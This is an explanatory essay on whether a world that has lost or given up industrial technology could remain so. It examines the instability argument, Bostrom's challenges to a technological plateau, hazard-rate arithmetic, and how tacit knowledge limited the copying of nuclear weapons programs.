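# Could a world that has given up advanced technology stay that way?

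## What would count as a stable world without advanced technology?

The world is in a low-technology state when no society has advanced technology, meaning technology that depends on industry: powered machinery, mass-produced metals and chemicals, electricity, and whatever people build on them. Humanity lived in this state until the Industrial Revolution, about 250 years ago. Philosophers and risk researchers who study the long-term future sometimes ask whether humanity could return to it and stay there for thousands of years. The question is hard because people would now know that industry is possible, some of the know-how would still exist, and some groups would want to use it.

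To count, a world must be without advanced technology everywhere. A valley of farmers who live without electricity is not enough if the next country has power stations.

### Where the line falls

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technology" to mean all the useful information that people pass on through culture, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. In that sense, nobody has ever lived without technology. Worlds without technology in the narrower sense, meaning technology that depends on industry, could still differ greatly. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues divide the possible survivors of a global catastrophe into those who have neither farming nor industry and those who farm but have no industry.

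A world without farming would be nearly empty by present standards. Bostrom puts the world's population at about 5 million when everyone hunted and gathered, about 200 million by the year 1, and a billion only around 1835. Such a world would also have to develop farming before industry, because farming produces the food surplus that frees some people to do other work. Climate might delay farming. Humans have had roughly their present mental capacities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, yet farming began only in the last 10,000, during an unusually steady warm period. Baum and colleagues suspect that this favorable climate was a precondition.

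Farming without industry is a much broader category. It includes both Neolithic villages and imperial Rome, which had iron tools, writing, roads, large cities and a professional army. A world of societies like Rome has surplus food and specialists, so it is a good deal closer to industry than a world of foragers, though how much closer is disputed.

A looser definition could allow the steam pumps and cast iron of Britain in 1800 and rule out only what came later. Under the definition used here, Britain in 1800 already had advanced technology, because it had powered machinery and the workshops to make more of it. A watermill is also a powered machine, but a carpenter and a smith can build one from local materials. It therefore doesn't depend on industry, and a low-technology world could have any number of them. A charcoal furnace that produces iron by the ton is harder to classify.

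Two people who disagree about whether a low-technology world could last may have different levels of technology in mind. Unless someone specifies another level, the sensible default is farming without industry, because most people who survived a collapse or gave up industry would probably try to live that way.

### Three ways in

Researchers discuss collapse more than any other route. According to Roman's summary in *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. When a society loses that much organization, it loses technology too, because running a steelworks or a power grid takes thousands of people working together. As Bostrom points out, every collapse in the historical record was local, and other advanced societies carried on. A collapse would have to be global to produce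 a low-technology world.

What a collapse leaves behind depends on its cause. A pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact, while a nuclear war would probably destroy the cities of the countries involved. In most scenarios, Baum and colleagues expect libraries and bookshops to hold instructions for purifying water and growing food, and the ruins to hold refined metal. The ruins would also be evidence that industry once worked. But the survivors might be mainly subsistence farmers and foragers who have never worked in a factory. The ruins might inspire them, or they might reject industry because they blame it for the catastrophe.

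Relinquishment is a deliberate decision to give up a technology, or technological development in general. If nearly everyone decided to give up industry, they could wind it down in order and choose what to keep. Engineers would still be working until the end, so people would start with more knowledge than after any collapse, unless they chose to destroy the records. They would also start with a shared reason for living as they did, which survivors of a collapse would not get from the collapse itself. But more than eight billion people now depend on industrial farming and transport, compared with a world population of one billion in 1835. Better crop varieties would let a world without industry support somewhat more people than it could then, but relinquishment would still have to be spread over generations while the population fell, or it would become a catastrophe.

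Giving up advanced technology differs from what Bostrom usually means by relinquishment, which is a halt to further development. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he calls a general halt "exceedingly unpromising", partly because it would require invention to cease almost everywhere. A low-technology world would require people to give up things they already have, which a halt would not, but it would allow some invention to continue. Farmers could go on breeding better wheat and designing better ploughs, as long as nobody built industry.

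The third route is imposition, in which some people forbid advanced technology to the rest. In the same essay, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. After several cities have been blown up, governments outlaw glass, seize batteries and magnets, pay informers and execute offenders on the spot. People abandon the cities and do without electricity. Almost all knowledge survives, because everyone remembers what the ban is for. Pieces of glass lie about the landscape, and some people have hidden their batteries. Many people obey out of fear.

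The enforcers in the story, however, rely on continuous digital monitoring and perhaps on a few guarded depots of forbidden material. Because they still have advanced technology, that world is not in a low-technology state. It would enter one only if the enforcers gave up their equipment too.

A world can also combine these routes. If survivors of a nuclear war outlawed engines, their world would have lost advanced technology through collapse and stayed without it through relinquishment. If a few of their towns forced the ban on the others, it would also have stayed that way through imposition.

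### What "stable" means

Ecologists have long had trouble with the word "stability". Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions* and concluded that the general term was too ambiguous to be useful. They replaced it with constancy (staying essentially unchanged), resilience (returning to the earlier state after a temporary disturbance) and persistence (continuing through time).

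A world without advanced technology could be stable even if empires rose and fell and populations doubled or halved, as they did for thousands of years before the steam engine. It would need to return to low technology after a disturbance, as a ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. Lasting a long time is not enough to show this, since a ball on a level table also lies still until somebody touches it. The world before farming lasted well over 200,000 years, but no one then knew how to build an engine, so its long duration is no evidence that people would have refused one.

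We should therefore look for resilience, especially to rebuilders, meaning any group that tries to restore advanced technology. In a resilient low-technology state, rebuilders fail, lose interest, or other people stop them, and the world remains without industry. Grimm and Wissel also want every stability claim to specify its variable, reference state, and scale in space and time. Here the variable is whether any society has advanced technology, the reference state is that none has, and the spatial scale is the planet.

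A definition of stability needs a rule for temporary returns to advanced technology. If a town builds a steam engine and its neighbors smash it two years later, the low-technology state has survived a disturbance. If a country runs railways and power stations for eighty years and then collapses, the low-technology state ended once that industry was running, and any later one is new. Without such a rule, a world that industrialized and collapsed every few centuries would count as stable.

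A state of the world can also be resilient for different reasons. People may be unable to leave it because the fuel or the skills are gone, or they may be able to leave but those with power keep deciding against it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can shape the very distant future, treats the second situation as a central case of lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that people or circumstances make persist for a very long time. Where the knowledge to rebuild exists and some people want to use it, inability can explain less of the stability, and more of it has to come from what people choose or what they prevent others from doing.

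A definition of stability also needs to specify how long the world must last. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines a persistent state as one that the world, once in it, is expected to stay in for an extremely long time. Expected time is an average, so a few very long-lasting worlds can make it high even if most break down quickly. If one low-technology world in a hundred lasted a million years and the other ninety-nine broke down within a generation, the average would still be above 10,000 years. It is safer to choose a duration and estimate the probability that the world lasts that long.

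Five hundred years is about twenty generations. Ten thousand years is roughly the age of farming and twice the age of writing. "As long as the species lasts" could mean a million years, which Greaves and MacAskill use for an Earth-bound humanity that lasts as long as a typical mammal species. That would include up to ten ice-age cycles, if the past rhythm of about 100,000 years resumed.

These durations require very different hazard rates. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the low-technology state ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. For an even chance of lasting 500 years, *h* can be no higher than about 1 in 720. For 10,000 years the limit is about 1 in 14,000, and for a million years about 1 in 1.4 million. In practice, the rate might fall as old skills died out, or rise as the population grew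 and more people had time to tinker.

### Why the question matters to people who disagree about the answer

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run futures into four types. In extinction, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, technological civilization never escapes a cycle of collapse and recovery. In a plateau, technology levels off near or somewhat above its present level and stays there. In posthumanity, technology or wealth grows enough to radically change the human condition.

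A permanent low-technology state is a kind of plateau, though a lower one than Bostrom has in mind. It would look the same to someone living in it as the temporary trough after a collapse.

For those who hope that humanity will keep developing, a permanent low-technology state would be a disaster. It is a form of what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which people have nearly all the capabilities that physical law allows. The term also covers a world that kept today's factories for ever and never improved on them. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, a category that covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) likewise lists an irrecoverable loss of civilization alongside extinction. His description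 fits a foraging world better than a planet of farming empires, which might still count as civilized, but the worry about lost potential applies to both.

Other people want such a world. Anarcho-primitivists hold that farming and industry made human beings less free, and some radical environmentalists would give up industry for the sake of other species. They have as much reason to care about durability as their opponents do. There is little point in giving up antibiotics and fertilizer to be rid of industrial weapons if a neighbor is building those weapons again three centuries later. And if industry does return, the collapse that removed it was not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, however many people it killed. *The Future of Humanity* calls such an event "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

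## Why do many writers expect such a world to fail?

Many writers expect industry to return. Bostrom, for example, finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive without ever being able to rebuild. The usual reasoning, called the instability argument, is that a low-technology state must end because the knowledge survives and someone will eventually use it. This argument depends on five claims, and if any one of them is false, the world could stay without industry indefinitely.

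### The argument in full

1. Enough knowledge of advanced technology survives, or people can rediscover it.
2. At most times, some group wants to use that knowledge.
3. Rebuilding is feasible with the fuel, ores, food and labor that such a group can get.
4. Once a group has succeeded, nobody can put it down.
5. Nothing prevents attempts forever.

If all five hold, rebuilders keep trying, one group sooner or later succeeds, and the low-technology state is over.

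The conclusion depends on every premise. If the knowledge were gone and nobody could rediscover it, people might dig coal and tell stories about flying machines but still have no idea how to make a boiler that holds pressure. It is hard to believe that they would never work it out, since people once developed industry without a manual.

Surviving knowledge would have no effect if nobody wanted to use it, so the argument that such a world would fail needs a premise about motive. The premise requires only that, at most times, some group wants to use the knowledge. An aversion that covered most countries, or lasted a few centuries, would not refute it.

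Rebuilding might also be infeasible. Groups could try in every generation and run out of fuel, or fail to grow enough food to support miners. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked Ord for examples of disasters short of extinction, including irrevocable collapse, he described a catastrophe that brings down civilization and also ruins the environment. In that example, only the ruined environment would stop people from starting again.

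A low-technology world could survive attempts to rebuild advanced technology in two ways. Rebuilders might succeed and then be defeated, for example if neighbors destroyed every steam engine a town built. Or they might be stopped before they finished, for example if inspectors always found the workshop before it became an arms factory. In that case the world could last even if it could not defeat a finished arms factory.

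The premises also have to be true in the same place and at the same time. A monastery with a complete set of engineering books is no threat to the low-technology state if the coal is on another continent and the only people who want engines cannot read. Someone who is fairly confident of each premise should be less confident that all of them are true. As an illustration, if five independent premises were each 90 percent likely, the chance that all five are true would be 59 percent. The actual premises probably aren't independent, since good surviving manuals would also make rebuilding easier, so the drop in confidence should be smaller.

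### The group that ignores the ban

The best-known argument that somebody will always refuse to give up a technology came from a dispute about much newer ones. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up some lines of research for its own safety. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the newer technologies would let small groups cause disasters with knowledge alone. Defensive shields seemed to him either unworkable or as dangerous as the threat, so he called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative".

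Joy's precedent was the United States, which gave up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy thought that checking compliance would be difficult but possible, with inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists brave enough to report their colleagues. But Joy also accepted the instability argument's assumption about knowledge. Uranium has to be mined and refined, whereas anyone can copy ideas, and "once they are out, they are out." Joy therefore wanted people to stop before they made the dangerous discoveries, but a world that gave up industry would already have made them.

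The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle answered Joy in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, Merkle held that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If it is 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will develop the technology. On this view, a ban doesn't prevent a technology from being developed but leaves the work to less responsible people, because the most responsible are the first to drop out.

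Merkle was talking about an industrial world, where people who ignored a ban could buy their instruments. In a low-technology world of a billion people, 0.01 percent is still 100,000 people. But they would be scattered, and would have to sink mines and build furnaces before they could make anything the rest had given up. By Joy's distinction, industry is closer to nuclear weapons than to nanotechnology, because it requires materials and large facilities as well as knowledge.

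"Not effective at all" is also too strong. Persuading 99.99 percent of people is different from removing 99.99 percent of the danger. If the remaining 0.01 percent includes everyone who would ever have built an engine, near-universal compliance achieves nothing. But if the ban removes 99.99 percent of the yearly chance that industry returns, and that chance is constant, the expected wait is 10,000 times as long. Merkle is right in either case that those who eventually rebuild would be people who had ignored everyone else's wishes.

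In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) similarly predicted that if people abandoned broad areas of technology, the work would go underground and the least responsible practitioners would have a monopoly on it. He also wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for competing companies and nations. Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, such as a proposed guideline against building nanotechnological devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and described his disagreement with Joy as one about how broad relinquishment should be. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society, wanted to renounce all technology, which Kurzweil dismissed as neither desirable nor feasible.

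Kurzweil's reasons apply less well to a world that has already lost its industry. A country that abstains from technology falls behind rivals that have factories, but if nobody has factories, the competitive pressure starts only when the first rebuilders begin to get results. Kurzweil also agrees with Kaczynski that the parts of modern technology depend on one another, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad. If so, rebuilders also could not bring back one useful machine without the steel, machine tools and chemistry that go with it. Needing all of these would make their work slower and harder to hide.

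### Well-meaning groups can break ranks too

Merkle and Kurzweil both expect irresponsible people to break a ban. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that someone can break a ban even when everyone involved wants what is best for all.

Their model has *N* agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects all of them. Each agent estimates how good the step would be for the group, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of mistakenly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows. In one example, the harm is as large as the typical error, and a single agent misjudges the step about 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 percent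 with four agents and, by the same formula, 97 percent with twenty.

In a low-technology world, some town would probably decide that a return to industry was good, even if it were really bad for everyone and every town cared about everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their model also covers the reverse case, where a plan needs everybody's cooperation and any one agent can spoil it. Keeping the whole planet free of industry is such a plan.

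The model assumes that the agents' errors are independent. People who grow up with the same scripture, or the same memory of a catastrophe, will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand such towns may behave more like ten. Several of the historical examples also involve a single act that nobody could undo. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, where they multiplied and spread. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the four governments thought to have it had all kept it secret. Building a railway, by contrast, takes many people years of work, and a town can abandon the project at any point.

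Well-meaning agents can also protect themselves by talking to one another before acting, deferring to the majority, or acting only when their own estimate of a step's value is well above zero. With four agents and some standard assumptions about the errors, the best policy is to act only if the step looks better than neutral by at least the size of a typical error. A low-technology society could make this caution a custom, but the custom would have no effect on a group that cared only about its own advantage.

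### Bostrom's four challenges

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks whether technology could rise somewhat above its present level and then stay there permanently. Physical law does not seem to require such a halt. Difficulty would not explain it either, as long as the work divides into feasible steps, because people with unlimited time could take them one after another. (The steps to rebuild industry are more clearly feasible than the steps to anything still uninvented, because people have taken them all before, although doing so used up some of the coal and ore they relied on.) The remaining possibility is that humanity decides to stop, or that its institutions and attitudes unintentionally halt progress. Bostrom raises four challenges for this explanation.

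Enough people would first have to become unwilling to pursue advanced technology, and they would have to stop a process of research and innovation that now looks unstoppable. If they gave up industry on purpose, this would be if anything harder than Bostrom suggests, since they would be surrendering things they use every day. It would be easier after a collapse that had already stopped the process. Survivors would only have to keep it from restarting, and they may have good reason to hate what they lost.

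The decision must then bind the whole world, so that no country or underground movement can carry on with advanced technology. Research can be hidden in a few rooms, but a steelworks cannot, because it gives off smoke and needs wagonloads of ore. An underground movement in a low-technology world could probably do little more than keep books and practise small crafts. But people without telegraphs or engines would also be slow to learn what a distant country was doing, so the ban would be very hard to police across an ocean, even if it were easy to police within a day's ride.

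Relinquishment must also be permanent. Bostrom asks how such a policy could avoid being overturned for tens of thousands of years or more, several times as long as writing has existed. Having little technology does not make this easier. Every generation has to make the same decision again, including generations that may be hungry and know of industry's harms only from what they have been told.

Bostrom's last challenge follows from the other three. Whatever makes people unwilling to develop technology further, spreads that policy everywhere and keeps it in force must not itself transform humanity. A government might halt technological development by using mind-control technology to change people's motives, or by monitoring everyone on Earth and directing their behavior. Bostrom doubts that people in such a world would still be living in anything like the human condition. In that case, technology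 would have taken them past the plateau it was meant to preserve. A low-technology world faces a stricter version of this problem, since its enforcers cannot even use electricity.

Bostrom remarks that a cause affecting only some civilizations cannot explain an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, because eventually a civilization will arise that the cause does not affect. Similarly, a religion that holds in most countries, or a fuel shortage in most regions, cannot account for a permanent low-technology state. A lasting cause would have to reach every group that might rebuild, in every century.

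Bostrom concludes that a plateau is relatively unlikely, but he does not claim to have proved that nobody could meet these challenges.

### What the completion conjecture leaves open

Bostrom's doubts about plateaus rest on a more general idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares this to pouring sand into a large box, where the sand is research effort and the box is the space of possible capabilities. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box will fill if they keep pouring.

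Bostrom allows that the conjecture may be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might continue research forever without happening to develop the one technology that would have provided it. The first possibility does not apply to industry, since people have already built it.

The conjecture applies only if the effort continues, so it does not show that industry is bound to return. Bostrom notes that someone who believes in a lasting low-technology world can accept the conjecture in full and deny that the effort will continue. Anyone who argues that such a world is unstable therefore has to show separately that people would keep trying.

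Bostrom's conjecture creates a difficulty for partial bans. Farmers in a low-technology world might go on breeding wheat and improving ploughs, and Bostrom expects general progress of this kind to spread to neglected areas. It may open an indirect route to a capability, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Better ploughs need better iron, and a smith who can cast large pieces of sound iron is some way toward making a steam cylinder. If Bostrom is right, a world that wanted to remain without industry could not just forbid engines and let everything else advance. It would have to keep invention slow in general, or keep reversing the advances that led toward industry.

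Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. A low-technology world with good libraries would already have much of the information needed for industry, but it would lack the mines, the machines and the decision to build them. The conjecture includes no prediction about those.

### How small chances add up

The instability argument implies that such a world will eventually fail, but not when. To estimate how long it would last, we need the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that it fails in any given year. If this rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is exp(−*hT*), or approximately (1 − *h*)^*T* when *h* is small. Nobody has measured *h*, so all the rates below are invented for illustration.

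A low-technology world ends as soon as one region rebuilds industry, so even very small regional chances can add up to a large risk. If the world had 1,000 regions, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of rebuilding, an isolated region would have even odds of going 69,000 years without industry. But the chance that at least one region would succeed is about 1 percent a year, so the world as a whole would have only a 50 percent chance of staying low-technology for 69 years. Its chance of lasting 500 years would be below 1 percent.

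For the world to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, the total hazard can be no higher than about 1 in 95,000 a year. If the 1,000 regions share that hazard equally, the limit for each is about 1 in 95 million a year. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a region full of people who know about engines is that safe.

The result depends heavily on how many regions could rebuild independently. If coal, iron ore and good farmland occurred together in only ten regions, and each had the same 1 in 100,000 chance a year, the half-life would be about 6,900 years. The regions may also not be independent. If a single event, such as the arrival of a good manual by ship, tends to start rebuilding in several regions in the same year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is lower than the sum of their separate chances.

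The hazard rate depends on how often people try to bring the technology back and how often they succeed. Many attempts that are each unlikely to succeed could produce the same rate as a few promising ones. If attempts were frequent, enforcers would have to stop nearly every one to keep the rate low.

If "99.99 percent effective" means that a ban removes 99.99 percent of the hazard, it would cut a total hazard of 1 percent a year to 1 in a million a year. Merkle would still be right that the ban fails in the end, but by the same arithmetic it would have a half-life of about 690,000 years and a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

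### If the hazard falls with time

A constant hazard rate, however small, guarantees eventual failure, but a falling one may not. The chance of lasting until year *T* is exp(−cumulative hazard), where the cumulative hazard is the sum of the yearly rates up to then. The chance of survival falls towards zero if this sum grows without limit, but stays above some positive value if the sum levels off at a finite number.

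Bostrom makes this point about cycles of collapse and recovery. He writes that the pattern will end "with probability one" unless the chance of breaking out of it falls toward zero fast enough. Suppose a low-technology state has already lasted 100 years, and let *t* be its age in years. Its chances of lasting longer under four invented hazard rates are as follows.

| Hazard rate per year | Rate in year 100 | Chance of reaching year 1,000 | Chance of reaching year 10,000 | Chance of reaching year 1,000,000 |
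|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1% | 0.01% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1/*t* | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1/*t* | 0.1% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 100/*t*² | 1% | 41% | 37% | 37% |

Any hazard of the form *c*/*t* makes eventual failure certain, because the cumulative hazard keeps growing with the logarithm of time. With *c*/*t*², the cumulative hazard levels off. In the last row, almost all the danger comes in the first thousand years, and a world that stays without industry that long has a good chance of never industrializing again.

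There is reason to expect the yearly chance of failure to fall somewhat as the last engineers die, machines rust, and habits become traditions. To follow the last row, however, it would have to drop to a quarter of its previous value each time the age of the state doubles, without end. It would have to do so again between the years 5,000 and 10,000, when the skills and machines would be long gone and their loss could not lower it further. It seems more likely that the chance would fall for a while and then settle at some floor, and any floor above zero would mean eventual failure. The chance could also rise, for instance if people forgot why their ancestors had given up industry.

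Bostrom thinks a plateau is slightly more likely to last than a cycle, because a plateau can be completely static. His example is a very stable political system committed to preserving the status quo, with much greater powers of surveillance than any government has today. Such a system might make the risk of the plateau ending fall fast enough for it to last, but the system is hard to imagine without advanced technology.

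### If nobody knows the hazard

The formula gives a different result again when the true rate is unknown. Suppose the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 1 percent a year or 1 in 100,000 a year. The rate might be high because rebuilding is fairly easy, or low because some obstacle nobody has thought of makes it very hard. The world has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years at the higher rate and a 90 percent chance at the lower one, so its overall chance is about 45 percent.

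Anyone who thinks the instability argument is only probably right should leave a fair amount of probability for a very long low-technology state. An easy mistake is to average the two rates first, which gives about half a percent a year. A world with that constant hazard would have less than one chance in a billion billion of lasting 10,000 years. But averaging the rates treats uncertainty about which world we are in as if it were a moderate danger in every world.

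In this example the hazard would also appear to fall, even though neither rate changes. After 1,000 years without a successful attempt, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that the world is the safe kind. Its people could reasonably expect many more quiet centuries, even if their traditions had not grown any stronger.

Uncertainty of this kind only delays failure. By the millionth year, the chance of survival is about 1 in 44,000. The world has some chance of lasting forever only if we give some weight to the possibility that the hazard is exactly zero, or that it falls fast enough for its sum over time to level off. A permanent lack of fuel might reduce the hazard to zero. It is much harder to believe that people's continued refusal to use the technology would do so.

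### Failing eventually and failing soon

A low-technology world with a constant total hazard of 1 in 95,000 a year is certain to fail if humanity survives long enough, but it would last 95,000 years on average, more than nine times as long as people have farmed. If the hazard instead fell over time as 0.1/*t*, the world would still be certain to fail, but its chance of surviving would not drop to 10 percent for a trillion years, long after the Earth is gone. In either case, natural extinction could easily come first.

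People who regard permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe have the most reason to care whether such a world eventually fails. For people who want to live without industry, and want their descendants to do the same, such a world would be a great success if it lasted 50,000 years, even if it was bound to end.

Bostrom's arguments are mostly about eventual failure. When he discusses whether difficulty could hold technology back, he says he is not much concerned with timescales there, and he doesn't need to be when the subject is humanity's final destination. The five premises also don't establish how soon failure would come. They can all be true whether one serious attempt happens every 20,000 years or a dozen towns have boilers running within a lifetime of the collapse.

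## How much of the knowledge would survive?

The instability argument assumes that enough knowledge of advanced technology survives, or that people can rediscover it. Much of what an industrial society knows is not in its libraries. A good welder cannot write down everything that makes a weld hold, and a factory runs because hundreds of people each know a different part of the work. Defenders of the assumption usually argue that no catastrophe would burn all the chemistry and engineering books, since libraries everywhere hold them. Even if those books survive, nearly all the other knowledge could be lost for good.

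### Kaczynski's two kinds of technology

Kaczynski, who murdered three people with mail bombs, wrote six paragraphs in his manifesto about whether people could lose industrial technology and stay without it. That question is about history and engineering, so his crimes don't affect whether his answer is right.

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski responded to the objection that a revolution against technology must fail because technology has always advanced. He distinguished small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from organization-dependent technology, which only a large, specialized society can make or maintain. He knew of no significant case in which people had lost small-scale technology, but he thought they do lose organization-dependent technology when the society that supports it breaks down.

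Kaczynski's example is Rome. After the empire fell, any clever village craftsman could still build a water wheel, and a skilled smith could still make steel by Roman methods. But the aqueducts fell into disrepair, builders forgot how to make Roman roads, and European cities did not match Roman sanitation until fairly recently. He thinks technology seems to always advance only because nearly all of it was small-scale until a century or two before the Industrial Revolution. Most of what people have invented since then depends on organization.

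A refrigerator, for example, needs factory-made parts or a modern machine shop. If a few village craftsmen somehow built one, they would still need a suitable gas and a source of electricity, so they would have to dam a stream and build a generator, which takes a great deal of copper wire. An icehouse would be much easier to build. Kaczynski concludes that refrigeration would soon disappear if industry broke down completely, and that after a generation or so it would take centuries to redevelop, as it did the first time. Technical books would be few and scattered, and people would have to rebuild their tools in stages, using each set to make the next.

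He adds that people might not want to rebuild. Four civilizations were about equally advanced in the late Middle Ages, but only Europe industrialized, and he says nobody knows why. He answers "Maybe" to whether society would eventually industrialize again, but dismisses the question because nobody can predict or control events 500 or 1,000 years ahead. He is therefore arguing for a long interruption, and someone who accepts the instability argument can agree with most of his argument.

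The refrigerator is a weaker example than it looks, because even a village of refrigeration engineers with perfect memories could not build one without a wire mill or power. The village would lose the knowledge later, after the engineers had farmed for forty years with no equipment on which to train anyone. The boundary between Kaczynski's categories can also move. Medieval craftsmen drew wire by hand, and Michael Faraday wound his own coils for the 1831 experiments that led to the electric generator, so a village could make a feeble generator if somebody there knew what to aim for. Other discoveries of the industrial age, such as the value of boiling water and washing hands before a birth, need no industry.

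Rome is a better example, though Kaczynski overstates it. Popes repaired several of the city's aqueducts in the eighth century, and Constantinople, where the Roman state survived, kept its water supply running for centuries. This fits his main point, since the technology lasted where the organization did. But a modern collapse would leave an enormous number of printed books, while Roman engineers left a small number of hand-copied ones. Kaczynski gives no reason to expect the surviving books to be few and scattered.

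Kaczynski's claim that the second time would take as long as the first is also open to challenge. *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, published on New Paradigms Forum, a website run by the former American nonproliferation official Christopher Ford, argues that people who built nuclear weapons from scratch once can build them again. Doing so would be "vastly easier" the second time because everyone knows it is possible and many people understand the basics. Kaczynski does not consider this advantage. Its size depends on what the survivors would still have to learn for themselves.

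### Skills that nobody writes down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) tested a similar claim on nuclear weapons, the technology that people most often say cannot be uninvented. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they asked how much of a bomb designer's knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that, like riding a bicycle, people learn by practice and from one another and that written instructions do not fully convey. If bomb design depends heavily on such skill, and designers stop working without training successors, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in what they call an "important (though qualified) sense". People could make them again, but they would have to reinvent part of the work.

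MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out three parts of the evidence, the first of which is the history of the original atomic bomb project. By 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, understood the basic idea well. Eugene Wigner warned a fellow physicist not to go there, because the work would be too easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. An early plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of their effort had gone into engineering problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

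MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgment to decide when to trust them. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried and failed to put everything a designer knows into a classified textbook. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, some senior people left and the younger staff came to trust their calculations too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how much the warheads were aging.

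These witnesses had a stake in the answer. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban is easier to defend if computers and documents are enough. But MacKenzie reports that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to deny it.

For a low-technology world, the most useful evidence comes from countries that tried to repeat the American development of the atomic bomb. In 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. This took four years, slightly longer than the original, and the project's scientific leader said afterwards that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Their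 attempt to copy the bomb took five years and produced a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb from about the mid-1970s, with money, foreign equipment and a thorough collection of published research, but had not succeeded by 1991, when it lost the Gulf War. An Israeli air raid destroyed its reactor in 1981, which explains some of the delay, but MacKenzie also blames a shortage of skilled people.

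This record supports only cautious conclusions. All these countries except Iraq succeeded, usually with little or no help from anyone who had built a bomb, and their first tests seem to have worked. Most of them also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how much of the time went into design. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a crude weapon might need much less skill. They note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the research, that South Africa took this kind of short cut.

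The record does show that a good description helps less than it seems to. Some of the best physicists in the world saved little or no time by having complete plans. They also had universities, machine shops and a chemical industry, none of which rebuilders in a low-technology world would have. The rebuilders would also lack the skills from related trades that helped every later bomb program.

A nuclear bomb, however, tolerates unusually little error, and builders can't learn much by repeatedly making bad ones. Early industrial machines were useful even when they worked badly. A steam engine that leaks and wastes most of its coal can still pump water out of a mine while its owner improves it. Rebuilders would therefore have to recreate a great deal of tacit knowledge, but at the start they could do so in small steps.

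### What happens when the system comes apart

An industry needs more than skill. For a nuclear weapons program, Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists chemists, materials specialists, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A country that loses any of these can lose the technology while its designers are still alive.

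In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) uses this to explain how a country could give up nuclear weapons for good. He treats a weapons program as a system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Materials include factories as well as plutonium. Meanings are people's shared beliefs about what the weapons are for and whether decent countries have them. A government has to keep these elements connected by training recruits, repairing buildings and persuading politicians to pay. If it stops, the system starts to break down.

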